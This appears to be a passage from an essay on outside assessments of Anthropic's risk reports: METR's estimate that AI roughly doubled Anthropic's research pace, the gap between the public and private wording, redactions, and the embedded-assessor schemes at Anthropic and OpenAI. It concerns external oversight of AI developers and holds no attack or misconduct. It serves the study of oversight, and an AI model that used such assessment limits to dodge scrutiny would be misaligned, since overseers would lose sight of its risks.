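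In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

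The difference in wording matters because nobody can measure the speed of research to within two per cent, so 1.97 can't be reliably distinguished from two. When METR later made its own estimate from benchmark scores, its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was safely under its threshold, when the private one implied it was about as likely as not to be near enough to matter.

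METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could hardly have raised this objection, because that report didn't include the decisive sentence.

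The other outside review of the August report drew on much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the internal version of the report. They could compare its claims with one another and with the evidence Anthropic had chosen to describe, but not with any wider body of internal data.

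### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's objection about the factor of two came out of a larger project, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

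METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with a clear specification. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence is mainly a trend in benchmark scores:

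- The main analysis gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, 12 times faster at their own work. Such gains may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher may set up an experiment in an hour and still wait a week for the result.

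Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace. Internal scores from unreleased models make that hard to believe. Before those scores were public, an outsider could have analysed all the public data correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

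METR found other evidence more persuasive than the benchmark trend, but it says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There is a good reason to redact a detailed account of how AI speeds up research. It would help any competitor who wanted to do the same, and faster competitors could make the danger worse. But the company decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all and thinks Congress should demand the full version.

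Within these limits, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

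Redaction mattered far less in the earlier reviews. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, but METR read them and said they had no large influence on its conclusions. METR could also tell the public that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to anyone's understanding. By November 2026, METR knew much more about Anthropic, but a larger share of its reasons were confidential, so the public could see less of the basis for its conclusions.

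Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research down again. Readers therefore know that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but can't check whether it missed one. The estimate of 80 per cent is also hard to check, because some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes is redacted. Readers can still compare METR's public conclusion with the company's public policy. Cotra, who had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, did this and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

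### The terms for embedded assessors

While METR was finishing this work, Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give a six-member METR team employee-like access, and it compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

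OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. How much each review arrangement narrows that gap depends on what the assessor is missing.

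Both should deal easily with unfamiliar terms and design facts, because an assessor who works beside the engineers can ask what a term means and get an answer quickly.

Reviewers' general knowledge depends on whom the company invites. METR knows AI research well, but in its February review it said it lacked expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It therefore didn't look deeply into Anthropic's claim that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in those fields. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities (Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside models), so together they may notice more than any one of them would alone.

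Employee-like access should help most with finding information that the developer's case leaves out. An assessor who can search the company's systems may find a document that nobody thought to send, such as the pump company's four complaints. An agreed scope protects less well against omissions because the two sides have to settle it before the assessor knows what there is to find. A broad scope might work nearly as well as employee-like access, but a narrow one could be little better than reading the report.

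Assessors who work inside a company risk adopting its employees' assumptions. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious reason to be lenient, but an assessor may still worry about losing access after a harsh report.

Neither arrangement lets the public see the redacted evidence. Without revealing any secrets, the companies could give the public a better reason to trust the assessors' conclusions by showing the same confidential evidence to two assessors, having each write down a conclusion before speaking to the other, and publishing both. Greenwell's two readers found mostly different faults in the same nine pages, and it would be useful to know whether METR and Apollo Research would also find mostly different faults in the same evidence.
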